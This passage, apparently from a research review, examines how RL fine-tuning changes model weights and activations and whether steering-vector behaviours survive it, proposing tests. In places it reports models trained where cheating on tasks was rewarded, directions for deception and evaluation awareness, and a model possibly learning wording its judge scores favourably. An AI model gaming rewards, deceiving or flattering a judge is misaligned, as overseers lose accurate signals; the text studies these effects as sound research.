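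The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers, and different runs tended to change the same ones. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated training with every other weight frozen. For DPO, 94% of the resulting weights matched those from full training to within 0.00001, and accuracy was slightly higher. (They could only choose the weights to freeze after a full run had shown which ones changed.)

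Removing the KL penalty made little difference in a GRPO comparison, where 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The number of weights that changed depended more on whether the training text resembled the model's own writing. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers changed only 9% of its weights, while DPO on unfamiliar text changed about 93%. Rollout-only steering trains the model on text it might not have written without steering, so VSPO may change more weights than ordinary GRPO. This effect should be limited, however, because the unsteered Qwen3-4B assigned fairly high probability to the steered answers.

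### Small changes that rounding hides

Many of the "unchanged" weights did change, but by too little to show up in the stored values. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. The Adam optimizer moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, and a typical RL learning rate is 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

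Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. Updates too small to change a stored value still accumulate in a more precise copy of the weights, which training software usually keeps. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both copies in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. An average GRPO update changed 99.5% of the weights in the precise copy, but only 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in a coarser 8-bit format. They saw similar sparsity in bfloat16 under four other RL setups and in models with up to 671 billion parameters.

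These are changes from one step to the next, and they build up over a run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the share of changed weights grows during training. Unlike Mukherjee and colleagues, it places most of the changes in the middle layers.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested most directly whether sparsity matters by repeating their training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse, so RL evidently doesn't need to leave most weights unchanged to work as it does. The optimizer also affects sparsity. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent changes far fewer weights than AdamW, probably because AdamW enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, and rounding would otherwise erase those steps.

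### The directions that RL seems to avoid

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that rounding only makes a deeper pattern visible. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts:

W = s₁u₁w₁ᵀ + s₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points along one direction, w, multiplies that by a strength, s, and writes the result along another direction, u. The principal directions are those of the parts with the greatest strengths. If one part has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, adding 0.1 to each increases the first by 1% and doubles the second.

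Zhu and colleagues propose that RL works through three "gates". First, learning from its own answers keeps the policy close to where it was. Second, the structure of the pretrained network steers the update away from the principal directions, where a small change would disturb the output most. Third, rounding hides the smallest changes. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same account to models that learn from a teacher's feedback on their own answers.

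In a recount using a test suited to bfloat16, RL had left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. The lowest RL figures came from a small model trained for thousands of steps, so a long run can change most of a network. The weights' principal directions rotated only slightly under RL, and their strengths stayed nearly the same. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more, even when the two methods reached similar math scores.

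They also identified the individual weights that contribute most to the principal directions. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and it changed small weights more often. In a separate test, RL learned more slowly when it could train only the half of the weights that contribute most than with any other selection they tried. Training only the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, came close to matching full training.

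Rounding could explain more of this than Zhu and colleagues allow. A large weight needs a large update before its stored value changes, and the weights that matter most to the principal directions are often large. Rounding would therefore also slow training restricted to those weights. It would also make separate runs change the same weights, because every run starts with the same small weights, which need only small updates to change. Across five RL runs from one model, with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance. In one matrix, 58% of the weights changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with an expected 43%. Measuring overlap among weights of similar size would show how much remains after accounting for rounding.

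The evidence the paper calls causal is weaker than it looks. The experiment rotated the weight matrices in two layers of a Qwen model and also reordered the attention heads in one of them, which changed the individual weights but not the model's output. RL then changed different positions in those layers, and the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. But reordering the heads moves their weights to new positions, so the updated positions would stop matching those of the ordinary run regardless of what determines where updates go.

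The stability of the principal directions is better evidence because it doesn't depend on counting changed weights. But it may partly reflect smaller updates, since a small update can't rotate strong directions far, no matter which way the update points.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer another explanation. For each weight θ, they calculate how sensitive the model's own answers are to it:

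F = average of (∂ log π(y) / ∂θ)²

They prove that the expected gradient of the reward for that weight can't exceed the typical spread of rewards on a prompt multiplied by the square root of F. Weights that barely affect the answers therefore get small gradients, whatever the reward is for. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 1% of weights with the highest F included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients.

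This seems to conflict with *The Path Not Taken*, which argues that RL avoids the most sensitive directions. They may both be right, because Adam adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move almost as far as one with large gradients. The paper also used the principal weights as a stand-in for sensitivity, because measuring it directly would have taken too much computation.

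Researchers also disagree about how many directions in an update matter. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates were nearly full-rank, meaning they changed almost every direction a matrix can act on. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a single rank-one component of each matrix's update, s·uwᵀ, accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning. Both findings can be true because rank counts every direction that changes, however slightly.

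### Does a small change protect a steered behavior?

RL could still overwrite a steered behavior even if it changes few weights and avoids the strongest directions, because a small set of the right weights can have a large effect. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng chose 0.1% of the weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base by their sensitivity before training and froze the rest. RL on those weights alone achieved 85% of the improvement from training the whole model, and RL on 5% of the weights achieved 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse.

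Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their small image classifier. It sometimes forgot an earlier task although its weights had barely changed, and in other runs its weights changed a lot without any forgetting.

Glass and colleagues steer with matrix edits, W − a·ddᵀW, that are also small in this sense. Each edit adds a single term of the form s·uwᵀ to the matrix, so adding one more such term can undo it. A full deletion makes the steered direction d as weak as possible, which on Zhu and colleagues' account makes it easy for RL to add something back there. Amplifying d could make it one of the strong directions that RL tends to leave alone. RL should then undo deletions more readily than amplifications. The existing results don't support this prediction, since refusal barely returned under RLHF after Glass and colleagues deleted its direction. They aren't a proper test of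 it, though, because there may have been little reward for refusing.

A bias that stores a steering vector could come out of RL unchanged because its updates added up to too little to change its rounded value. For an entry of 0.5, the rounding threshold is about 0.002, and reaching it takes about 650 steps in the same direction at the learning rate above. The RL runs on expert style lasted 100 steps. Even if the bias is unchanged, small changes to other weights could have canceled its effect completely.

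## What RL changes in the activations and whether steering directions survive

RL might change activations much as steering does, mostly by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream regardless of the prompt. If so, whether a steered behavior survives RL would depend largely on how that vector combines with the steering vector.

### Replacing RL's weight changes with vectors

To measure how much of RL's effect a constant shift in the activations can reproduce, researchers freeze the weights, use RL to train only one vector per layer, and compare the result with an ordinary run in which RL trains all the weights. Each vector starts at zero and is the same for every token of every prompt, so anything that depends on the prompt has to come from the frozen network.

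Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors with full training on four small models and two math datasets, which gave 16 combinations of model, training set and test set. The vectors did worse than full training in ten of these, by at most 6.9 percentage points, and better in five, by up to 7.9. They also trained small LoRA adapters, which can add something different for each token. The adapters came closer to full training in nine of the ten combinations where the vectors did worse. So part of RL's effect seems to depend on the input, but not a large part.

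Some of the improvement probably comes from formatting. With the vectors, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6% to 73.8% on grade-school word problems, but an answer earned the reward only if the model put it in a box. The original model may have solved some of these problems without boxing the answer, and a constant shift can easily produce the habit of boxing.

A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), repeated the comparison with a larger Qwen model and one of the same Llama models. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

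| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL, sampling each token | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Before RL, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| RL on the vectors only, sampling | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| RL on all the weights, sampling | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors gave about 96% of the improvement from full training in both models. But as the second row shows, Llama gained two thirds of that improvement, and Qwen about a third, without any training, by taking the most likely token at every step. Much of RL's effect here was to make the models choose more consistently among answers they already favored.

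A single vector can also have a large effect. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only one layer of Qwen, the best layer reached 40.1%. A vector at the last layer reached 29.4%, although no later layer processes it, so it can only change which token comes next. Its main effect was to make answers begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without a vector, gave about three quarters of the last-layer vector's improvement. In Llama, the last-layer vector favored "Step" and had a weaker effect.

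So the shift that RL learns when trained for correct answers can include a preference for certain wording. It's therefore quite possible that this shift overlaps with a vector for expert style, even if the reward doesn't depend on style.

### Image and video models

Diffusion transformers generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. RL can teach them to write requested words legibly or to put the right objects in the picture. Every prompt asks for different words and objects, so this might require changes that depend on the prompt.

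In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight published RL-trained models. They froze the pre-RL model and, without using the reward, fitted vectors to make its prediction at each denoising step match the RL-trained model's. The vectors could differ between early and late steps, and between passes with and without the prompt, but were the same for every prompt and every token of a given type.

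The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of RL's gain in reward on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. On prompts about objects that the original model had failed in all three of its other attempts, they recovered 97.7% of the gain. When Meral and colleagues trained vectors directly with RL, starting from zero, the vectors scored slightly higher than the published models on both rewards tested.

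Several controls support the result. Random vectors of the same length lowered a human-preference score by 4.7 points, while the fitted vectors raised it by 1.4. A LoRA with the same number of parameters, whose effect can vary with the input, did no better on any of the models compared. Meral and colleagues also gave copies of the original model random weight changes with about as large an effect as RL's, and vectors reproduced these only about half as well as they reproduced RL's changes.

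Vectors did worse at imitating supervised training that taught a model a new face. They recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, compared with 81% to 91% for a LoRA of the same size. A constant shift may be enough when training brings out something the model can already do, but not when training adds something new. The video results also cover only successful RL, and just two of the six RL-trained video models that Meral and colleagues examined had clearly improved on the reward.

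The paper's title overstates its evidence. The experiments show that a constant shift is enough to earn most of the reward, but not that RL made such a shift. When Meral and colleagues averaged the change RL made to the activations and added that average to the original model, it recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain. On legible text it recovered 21.5%, while the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the average kept 96% of their gain, so the largest average change was mostly not what improved performance on that task.

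The prompt-specific part comes from attention, through which image tokens take information from the prompt tokens. Meral and colleagues gave the image tokens the unsteered model's representation of the prompt and changed nothing else. The vectors then kept only 20.5% of their gain on legible text, and the RL-trained model kept 26.4% of its gain. Both methods seem to mainly change how the image tokens use the prompt, while the prompt supplies the words.

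The vectors also reproduced RL's side effects. RL for human preference reduced the variation in color to 55% of its original level, and the vectors reduced it to 54%. The variety among images for the same prompt fell to 52% in both cases. A shift that raises the reward can therefore also change the style, which might strengthen or counteract the style of a model that a developer has already steered.

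### Robot models with built-in vectors

In some robot models, RL's effect on the activations is partly a set of constant vectors already. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, again by removing noise in steps. Before each attention or feed-forward part, the main model, π0.5, adjusts its activations h:

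z = (1 + s) ⊙ norm(h) + b

Here norm(h) rescales h to a standard size, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors s and b depend on the denoising step but not on the image, the instruction or the robot's progress. So b acts like a built-in steering vector, and RL can change it.

Oh and colleagues subtracted the original b from the b after RL and added the difference to the original model at four strengths, from half to double the actual change. The table shows how often the robot completed its tasks.

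| Benchmark | Before RL | RL's shift added | Best of four strengths | Share of RL's gain at best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.8% | 84.4% | 88.2% | 50.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.4% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 89.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 60.3% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 55.3% | 63.8% | 46.1% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 59.4% | 59.4% | 62.9% |

The shift helped on every benchmark, but the last column somewhat overstates how much. The best strength differed between benchmarks, and choosing it after seeing the results favors strengths that scored well by chance. At the strength RL used, the shift recovered between 15% and 63% of the gain. The 89.5% is also a share of a gain of only 3.8 points. Doubling the shift on LIBERO-Goal lowered the success rate to 73.2%, well below where it started.

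In another experiment, Oh and colleagues kept RL's changes only in the modules that produce s, b and a similar vector, and reset all the other weights of the model's movement generator to their pre-RL values. π0.5 stayed within 1.6 points of its full post-RL performance on all four benchmark suites. But GR00T N1.5, a different robot model, fell from 90.3% to 61.3%, not far above the 54.4% it scored before RL. Keeping RL's changes everywhere except in those modules gave 57.9%, so most of GR00T N1.5's gain required both sets of changes.

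Language models like Qwen don't have modules of this kind, so the best evidence for them is still the work by Sinii and colleagues. It shows that a model can get most of the reward with constant vectors added to its activations, but not how much of the change from ordinary RL is such a shift.

### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

A developer who computes a vector for expert style before RL can check it afterward by computing it again from the trained model and comparing the two. Wu and Tang did this for three directions: taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being aware of an evaluation. They extracted each direction from the original model, from a model trained with RL where cheating was impossible, and from one trained with RL where cheating was rewarded. Every direction from a trained model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original version, an angle of about eight degrees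 or less.

Wu and Tang conclude that directions from the original model are still valid for measuring what happens in the trained ones, and their comparison is good evidence for this. But it shows only that the same pairs of sentences, none of them about coding, still differ in the same direction, not that adding the old vector would change the model's behavior as it did before.

The other way is to put an old vector into a changed model and see what it does. Sinii and colleagues moved their RL-trained vectors between related models. In the table, 1 means the borrowed vectors improved math accuracy as much as the model's own vectors, and 0 means they had no effect.

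| Model family | From the base model to the instruction-tuned one | From the instruction-tuned model to the base one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Vectors from a math-specialized version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.32 in the base model. Borrowed vectors did harm in one case, where those from the 7B math model scored −0.34 in the instruction-tuned 7B model. The drop was only 1 point, but the score looks large because the instruction-tuned model's own vectors added only 3 points.

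The first column is closer to the developer's situation because the vector comes from before the further training. The effect could still depend on the chat template, the fixed text around each question. The 0.74 for Llama came from using the same template in both models. With a different template, the borrowed vectors left accuracy at about 12%, while the model's own vectors raised it to 26%. This would make sense if the vectors work partly by setting the opening word, because the best opening word depends on the text before it.

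These scores look much worse than a cosine of 0.99, but the two measure different things in different models. Wu and Tang compared the same model before and after one RL run. Instruction tuning and math specialization are different from RL and probably change a model more, so these scores may understate how well a vector would survive a short GRPO run. A vector that RL trained for math accuracy may also be easier to disrupt than one computed from contrasting texts.

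Vectors computed from a trained model can transfer well to its base model. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran et al., 2024) computed vectors for instructions such as "answer in lowercase" from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and added them to the base models, which then followed the instructions more often. In the smaller base model, with 2 billion parameters, these vectors worked better than vectors from the base model itself. A vector computed after RL may therefore steer well because the trained model provides a clearer example of the behavior, so we can't infer from its success how well the vector computed before RL would have worked.

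Oh and colleagues compared one robot model, π0.5, before and after RL. They measured how far its activations pointed along the directions in which RL had shifted them, and used this to predict whether an attempt would succeed. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the predictions scored between 96 and 100 on three benchmarks, both before and after RL. On LIBERO-Goal the score fell from 98.9 to 68.0, though the second figure is based on few failed attempts, and on MetaWorld it rose from 74.2 to 90.1. How well a direction predicts success can evidently change during RL. Steering the trained robot along one of these directions still raised its success rate by 2 to 4 points on all five benchmarks, while random directions didn't help. But these directions came from RL, and a vector computed before RL might not work as well.

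### Adding the two vectors

Suppose that steering adds a vector v at some layer and that RL has the effect of adding a constant shift u at the same layer. The total is v + u. We can split u into a part along v, which strengthens or cancels the steering, and a part perpendicular to v, which leaves it alone. The fraction of the steering that remains is

1 + (u · v) / (v · v)

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, the first representing expert style and the second representing checking one's work. Later layers convert the first coordinate into the log-odds of an expert-style answer. Without steering, the log-odds are −1.5, so 18% of the model's answers are in expert style. Adding the steering vector v = (2, 0) raises the log-odds to 0.5 and the share of expert-style answers to 62%.

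| RL's shift u | Total v + u | Steering left | Expert share, vector on | Expert share, vector off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 100% | 62% | 18% |
| (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 100% | 62% | 18% |
| (1, 3) | (3, 3) | 150% | 82% | 38% |
| (−1.5, 3) | (0.5, 3) | 25% | 27% | 5% |
| (−2.5, 3) | (−0.5, 3) | −25% | 12% | 2% |

RL teaches the model to check its work equally well in the last four rows, but the expert style ends up between 12% and 82% with the vector on. If the developer has stored v in a bias, the column with the vector on shows the finished model's results.

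The danger depends on the component of u along v compared with the length of v, so the cosine between u and v is a poor measure of it. If u is (−2, 20), the cosine is only about −0.1, yet u cancels the steering completely.

The reward may not determine which row applies. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors for legible text twice, starting once from zero and once from RL's average change. The two sets had a cosine of only 0.33 but achieved nearly the same gain. If RL on a language model can also reach the same accuracy through quite different shifts, the component along v could depend on where training starts or on chance. But language models may have fewer shifts that work equally well. When Sinii and colleagues required new vectors in Qwen to be perpendicular to the one they had already trained at the same layer, the new ones did worse.

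How a developer applies the steering also matters. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues added enough of the vector to bring the activation to a target level along v, rather than a fixed amount. In the example, a hook that did this would always bring the first coordinate to 2, so the expert share would be 62% in every row while the hook was on. RL could push hard against the style with no visible effect until the developer removed the hook.

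### Where later layers break the simple picture

A shift perpendicular to v leaves the behavior intact only if later layers compute the behavior from the component along v alone, and they may not. Suppose the log-odds of expert style depend on the first coordinate minus half the second, perhaps because an answer full of checks reads less like an expert's. The shift (0, 3) is perpendicular to v, but it would then lower the log-odds by 1.5 and the expert share from 62% to 27%. RL can also alter the later layers and so change the effect of v, even if the activations at v's own layer stay the same.

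Something like this happens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where Sinii and colleagues followed the shift from a first-layer vector through the network. By the middle layers, the shift's cosine with the vectors they had trained there was below 0.1. But by the end of the network, vectors from all layers but the last produced similar average shifts, with cosines of at least 0.75. Two shifts can therefore be nearly perpendicular in the middle of the network and still push the output in much the same direction. This also means u and v are only comparable at the same layer.

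Normalization causes a different problem, because it means RL can weaken the steering even when the shift it adds is perpendicular to v. Before each attention or feed-forward layer, the network rescales the activations to a standard size, so a large shift in one direction shrinks the components in other directions. Suppose steering changes an activation from (0, 4) to (2, 4). After rescaling to length one, the first coordinate is 0.45. If RL then adds (0, 6), the activation becomes (2, 10), and the first coordinate after rescaling is 0.20, a drop of more than half.

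The single-layer experiments show how much normalization can matter. Vectors at two of Qwen's later layers reached only about 21%, while those at the layers on either side reached 36% and 38%. Sinii and colleagues traced the loss to the normalization at the start of the next layer. When they trained a vector to act just after that step, it did about as well as the vectors at the neighboring layers.

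Attention can make one constant vector do opposite things for different tokens. A token decides how much to read from the others by comparing its query vector q with a key vector for each of them. Let m be the share of its attention that goes to steered tokens. If steering shifts all their keys by the same vector δ and nothing else changes, the derivation by Meral and colleagues gives

m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) × exp(q · δ / √d)

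where d is the number of entries in the query vector. Suppose m is 20%. If the exponent is 1 for some token, its share rises to 40%, and if the exponent is −1, it falls to 8%. They derived this for image tokens reading a prompt, but the same arithmetic applies to a language model with a hook that acts only on the tokens it generates, because the prompt's keys stay as they were. RL changes the queries, so it can change or even reverse the effect of a fixed vector. If the hook acts on every token, the shift in the keys cancels out, although steering also changes the queries and can redirect attention that way.

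With effects like these, two changes combined can also produce a result that neither produces alone, as in GR00T N1.5. The sum v + u is a reasonable first guess when both vectors are small, but becomes less reliable as they grow.

### A surviving direction with a lost behavior

Even where simple addition holds, recomputing the direction after RL would not detect the shift. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) on expert text and (1, 1) on elementary text, which gives v = (2, 0). If RL adds (−1.5, 3) to all activations, the averages become (1.5, 4) and (−0.5, 4). Their difference is still (2, 0), so the new direction matches the old one even though only a quarter of the steering is left. Any constant shift cancels in the subtraction, so the more RL acts like a constant shift, the closer the match has to be, regardless of what has happened to the behavior.

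Wu and Tang's trained models fit this pattern. One cheated on most problems and the other on hardly any, yet the shortcut direction in both was almost the same as in the original model. The models differed in how far their activations pointed along that direction. During training, the average shortcut score of the rollouts rose along with the rate of cheating when cheating was rewarded, but stayed about level when cheating was impossible.

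The old vector can still steer the model whether RL has strengthened or weakened the behavior. In every row of the worked example, adding v multiplies the odds of an expert-style answer by about 7.4. In the last row, the steered model still writes for experts in only 12% of its answers, less often than the original model did without steering. So the expert-style vector's continued effect on later VSPO checkpoints doesn't show whether the model's own use of that style had become more or less common.

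## How to test whether a steered behavior survived RL

Five measurements, taken together, can show whether RL preserved the behavior or overwrote it. Each compares the model after RL with the original model and with the steered model just before RL. Checking that the vector has kept its direction and still steers the model is not enough, because both can be true in either case. The table assumes that the behavior was in the weights when RL began and that no steering hook is active.

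| Measurement | Preserved | Entrenched | Overwritten | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior rate | As under steering | The same or higher | Near the original rate, or lower | Any rate |
| Projection of activations on the vector | As under steering | The same or higher | Near the original value, or lower | As under steering |
| Removing the vector's contribution | Behavior falls to about its original rate | Behavior falls, perhaps not all the way | Little change | Little change |
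| Adding the vector at several strengths | Same response as the steered model | Higher rates at low and negative strengths | Same response as the original model | Little response |
| Training steps to remove or restore the behavior | As many to remove as before RL | More to remove | Few to restore if traces remain | No clear prediction |

Adding the vector back distinguishes cancellation from a bypass, which can look the same in the weights. In both cases, the stored vector is still there but the behavior is gone. Adding more of the vector restores the behavior if RL canceled it with an opposite offset, but not if RL bypassed it.

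### Behavior rates need a control trained without steering

The behavior rate matters most to users, but RL can change it for reasons unrelated to steering, and the preservation score P doesn't separate those changes from changes in the steering effect. In the brevity test by Glass and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 170 tokens originally, 85 under steering and 77 after RLHF. The same RLHF shortened the unsteered model's answers to 131 tokens. Steering therefore made a difference of 85 tokens before RLHF and 54 after it, so only 64% of its effect remained, even though P was 1.09, which looks like entrenchment. Correcting for RLHF's effect on the unsteered model lowers the average P across all five models from 1.03 to about 0.86.

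How much of the steering effect was lost depends on the scale used to measure it. Steering shortened Llama's answers by 50% before RLHF and 41% after, so the loss is much smaller when measured as a proportion of answer length. Odds are better for comparing rates near 0% or 100%.

Comparing the final model only with the original can also hide a lasting effect of steering. SOLAR-10.7B refused 60% of harmful requests originally, 4% after steering and 62% after SFT. Without steering, the same SFT raised refusals to 79%, so the steered model still refused 17 percentage points less often than it would have otherwise.

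The scoring method also needs to be checked. Glass and colleagues compared their judge model with a search for phrases such as "I cannot" on 3,000 answers. The two methods gave the same label to 92.4% of the answers, and in most of the others the model began with a warning and then complied. If RL teaches a model to add warnings, a phrase search would count more refusals even if the model refuses no more often than before.

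### When the projection and the judge disagree

The projection measures how far a model's activations point along the vector. It takes little compute and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it can rise while the behavior weakens, or the reverse.

A 2026 Stanford course project studied how RL affects sycophancy, but it used a sycophancy vector only for measurement, so it did not test whether a steered behavior survives RL. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two-option science questions in which the user always stated the wrong answer as their belief. One reward was for correct answers only. Another also subtracted a judge model's score for deference to the user, and a third subtracted both that score and the projection on the sycophancy vector. The table shows changes from the original model on 200 new prompts.

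| Reward | Judge's score (0–100) | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −3.0 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Correctness and judge, seed 0 | −4.4 | +0.29 |
| Correctness and judge, seed 1 | −7.5 | +0.22 |
| Correctness, judge and projection | −1.7 (not significant) | −2.76 |

When the reward included only the judge's score, the answers became less sycophantic according to the judge but slightly more sycophantic according to the projection. The increases in the projection were only about a tenth of its standard deviation across answers (2.22). When the reward included both the judge's score and the projection, the projection fell by more than a standard deviation, but the judge's scores did not clearly improve.

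It isn't clear which measurement to trust. The judge that supplied the penalty also scored the final answers, so the model may have learned wording that this judge scores favorably. The vector came from open-ended questions and may not capture deference in a short explanation of a multiple-choice answer. It did control sycophancy in general, since adding it at a strength of 2 raised a separate sycophancy score from 4 to 90. This small study covered one model and one trait, and only one of the three rewards had a second seed.

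Its most useful method for other experiments is to have the original and trained models read the same text. When the original model read the answers of the model trained against the judge (seed 0), the projection rose by 0.32, compared with 0.29 when the trained model read them. RL had changed what the model wrote but had hardly changed how it represented a given text. When the reward included the projection, about a quarter of the drop came from how the trained model processed the text. For a steered model, this comparison would show whether a shift along the vector comes from the weights or only from the wording of the answers.

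Grant and colleagues found a larger mismatch in their supervised experiments with the "evil" vector. After training at a strength of 2, the model's projection on the vector was 7.0 below the original model's, but its answers still scored about 33 out of 100 for evil. A projection below the original model's therefore doesn't prove that a behavior is gone.

### Removing the vector's contribution

To test whether a behavior depends on a direction, researchers often set the activations' component along it to zero, but zero may be far from the component's usual value. In the Stanford project, the original model's projection on the sycophancy vector averaged −16, so setting it to zero would push the model toward sycophancy by about seven standard deviations.

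Blank and colleagues avoid this by replacing the trained model's component along the direction with the original model's. The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the direction as it was, so it undoes only what training changed along it. If expert style falls to its original rate after the swap, the behavior depended on the vector.

A behavior that survives the swap is weaker evidence of a bypass, because later layers may add the same direction again. The test should therefore cover several layers. A behavior can also disappear because the swap disrupts the model's writing in general. Swapping components along random directions and scoring coherence each time would show whether this happened.

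### Adding the vector at several strengths

Bas and Novak studied 50 behaviors and found that trait expression typically rose and then fell as steering got stronger, so testing at one strength isn't enough. The strength at which expression peaked varied within the range they tried, from 1 to 20. Personality traits and misaligned behaviors declined at lower strengths than stock characters such as pirates, while a minority of traits, mostly about formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Vectors built from more examples also worked at higher strengths. The distance between the positive and negative examples didn't predict how well a vector steered (r = −0.045), so a developer can't choose the right strength by inspecting the vector.

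Suppose expert style peaks when the weights and the added vector together supply 2 units of it. The original model's weights supply none, so adding 2 units brings it to the peak. If RL has entrenched the style and the weights now supply 1.5 units, adding 2 brings the total to 3.5, and the answers start to become incoherent. Testing only at 2 would therefore suggest that RL had weakened the style, when tests at −1, 0 and 1 would show that RL had strengthened it.

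Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) summarize such a curve by its slope in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered two chat models at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. At each strength, they measured the log-odds of the answer showing the trait against the other answer. They then fitted a line through these points and called its slope, the change in log-odds per unit of steering strength, "steerability". A straight line makes sense only for strengths below the curve's peak.

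Averages can also hide differences between prompts. For several behaviors, the vector pushed the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. Steerability also tended to be lower when the prompts differed from those used to build the vector. After RL, a flatter average curve could mean that the vector has less effect on every prompt or that it now pushes answers in the wrong direction on more prompts, so it's worth computing the slope for each prompt.

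A steering vector should be tested on questions that weren't used to build it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) built a vector from the average shift that supervised fine-tuning had produced in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. It used half of the questions to build the vector and the rest to test it, although 45 of the 120 test items still shared a prompt with an item used to build it. Adding the vector to the original model raised the rate at which the model followed a biasing cue from 18% to 87% or 88%, depending on the layer. A random vector of about the same length left the rate at 17% or 18%. Higher strengths never increased the effect, and the highest strength lowered accuracy.

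### Counting training steps

A behavior might be just as common after RL but harder to train away. One can test this by training the model against the behavior and counting the steps until it falls to a chosen rate. If the behavior has disappeared, one can compare how quickly the model relearns it with how quickly a model that never had it learns it. Fast recovery suggests that the earlier training left the underlying ability intact, as the relearning experiments on small transformers showed.

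The number of updates needed to reduce a behavior depends heavily on its starting rate. In the simple model of one update, a fixed penalty needs about 17 times as many updates to bring a behavior from 99% to 50% as from 80% to 50%, because each update has little effect when the behavior is almost always present. So expert style would seem much more entrenched in a model that shows it 99% of the time than in one that shows it 80% of the time, even if it has the same source in both. Starting the count when both models reach the same rate, say 80%, removes most of this difference. The runs also need the same learning rate, prompts and reward.

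### A minimal experiment

Expert style in Qwen3-4B is a practical behavior to test because Zhang and colleagues have already built a vector for it and trained several baselines. The full design crosses the four arrangements with three rewards and two reference policies, for 24 conditions.

All three rewards give 1 for a correct answer. One adds 0.2 for expert style, one subtracts 0.2 for it, and one ignores style. The judge that supplies the bonus should not also score the final models. The correctness-only reward is neutral only if both styles succeed equally often, which should be checked before training. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes how such a reward otherwise favors the more successful style. In that paper, a model trained with rewards for correct answers was judged less "kindergartener-like" when playing a kindergartener than a comparison model.

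The reference policy for the KL penalty can be either the unsteered model or the steered one. This choice is more likely to affect the result with a coefficient of 0.04 than with 0.001, because a weak penalty has little effect in a short run.

For arrangement 4, storing the vector as a bias would nearly duplicate always-on steering, because a bias hardly changes in 100 steps. Fine-tuning the model on its own steered answers is more informative. The fine-tuning should continue until the model writes for experts as often without the vector as it did with it.

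Three controls are necessary:

- RL on the unsteered model with each of the three rewards, to measure how RL changes the style by itself.
- A random vector of the same length, because random directions gave nearly half of ASE's extra gain in math.
- An unrelated meaningful vector, such as one for a confident rather than a cautious tone, which Zhang and colleagues also tested with VSPO. The developer should first check that it doesn't change expertise scores.

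If confidence fades as quickly as expertise, RL is probably pulling the model back toward its usual way of writing, whatever the style. It would be better to test more than one control vector of each kind. When Grant and colleagues tried to protect a model from malicious data, a random vector left 98% of the trait in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%. But when they used sycophancy prompts as the control, the evil score ranged from 12 to 84 depending on the prompt's wording.

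Comparing arrangement 4 with RL on the unsteered model answers the main question, provided both use the reward that ignores style and an unsteered reference. Suppose RL raises the expert share from 60% to 70% in the steered model and from 5% to 8% in the unsteered one. The difference in log-odds between the models is about 3.3 both before and after RL, so RL has preserved the effect of steering. Changing only the reward then shows how much reward pressure the style can withstand, and changing only the reference shows whether the KL penalty helps preserve the style or remove it.

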